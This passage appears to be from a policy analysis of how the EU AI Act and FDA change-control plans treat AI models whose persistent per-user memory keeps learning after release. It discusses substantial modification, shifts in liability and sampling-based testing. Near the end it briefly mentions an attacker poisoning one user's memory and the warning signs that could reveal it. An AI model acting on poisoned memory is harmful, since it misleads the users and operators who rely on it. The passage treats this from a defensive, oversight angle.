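Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Arguably, a system's design doesn't change when its memory fills up under the same update rule. If regulators agree, a system released before the requirements start to apply could keep learning for years without having to meet them.

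The US Food and Drug Administration has a comparable arrangement for medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, validate and implement them, and what effect they will have. The agency reviews the plan with the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one.

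This works well for changes such as a yearly update on new patient data, which a manufacturer can validate before any patient depends on it. For a Titans memory, the manufacturer would probably have to present the update rule as part of the approved device, with evidence from many histories, and use the plan for changes to the rule itself.

A plan for one system can also leave out its effects on others. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hospital in which one AI model rates patients' risk before surgery and two others use the rating. A routine update to the first model, fully covered by its plan, changes what a high rating means. The other two models, though unchanged, may then receive inputs outside the range on which their developers validated them. A memory that slowly changes one model's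 answers could have the same effect.

### Whether one user's memory counts as a modification

The legal texts quoted here do not mention memory states, and the EU's guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation when CERRE published its paper in June. On the wording alone, whether a memory update counts as a modification depends first on whether the state lasts. If the memory resets after each text, updating it is hard to distinguish from ordinary input processing, and nobody treats a prompt as a modification. A state that lasts for months better fits the Act's idea of continued learning, which *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

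Even so, a lasting per-user state would probably not be a substantial modification if the provider had described the memory in the initial assessment. Under any other reading, a product with a million users would need a million assessments, which would be unworkable. But Article 43(4) covers changes in performance as well as changes to the system, and the recital adds that the provider must have assessed them. A provider can fix the update rule in advance, but the memory's effect on performance depends on what each user enters.

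Providers could deal with this by committing to measurable limits, such as keeping accuracy on a fixed set of questions within two points of the released model's and resetting every state after 90 days. A state outside those limits would no longer be a predetermined change, and would need a new assessment if it affected compliance. CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice in how broadly they define the initial assessment. Without measurable limits, a provider could write only that "the system adapts to its user" and then claim that almost any change was foreseen and therefore exempt from a new assessment.

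Responsibility could also move from the provider to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. CERRE discusses an HR department that changes how a hiring tool ranks candidates, using only the settings the vendor supplied. The risks may change even though the code and training data do not, and CERRE leaves open whether this counts as a substantial modification. A company that fills a hiring tool's memory with its own past decisions would be in a similar position, but it might not realise it had changed the tool.

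Most of this does not yet apply to ordinary chatbots. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems generally have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no examined baseline to measure a change against. The rules for high-risk systems become relevant when someone uses a chatbot for a high-risk purpose.

An operator with a million states can test only a sample. If 1% of states cause a failure that the tests can detect, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the failure affects one state in 100,000, the sample must be about 300,000 for the same chance. Random sampling can therefore reveal a common problem with the update rule, but it is a poor way to find the one user whose memory an attacker has poisoned. To find that user, the operator needs warning signs from individual memories, such as an unusually large change or a shift in how often the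 model refuses requests.

A test result also applies only to the copy tested, because the live memory keeps changing. If a later copy fails, the operator can restore the last copy that passed and replay the log from there, leaving out the text that caused the failure if anyone can identify it.
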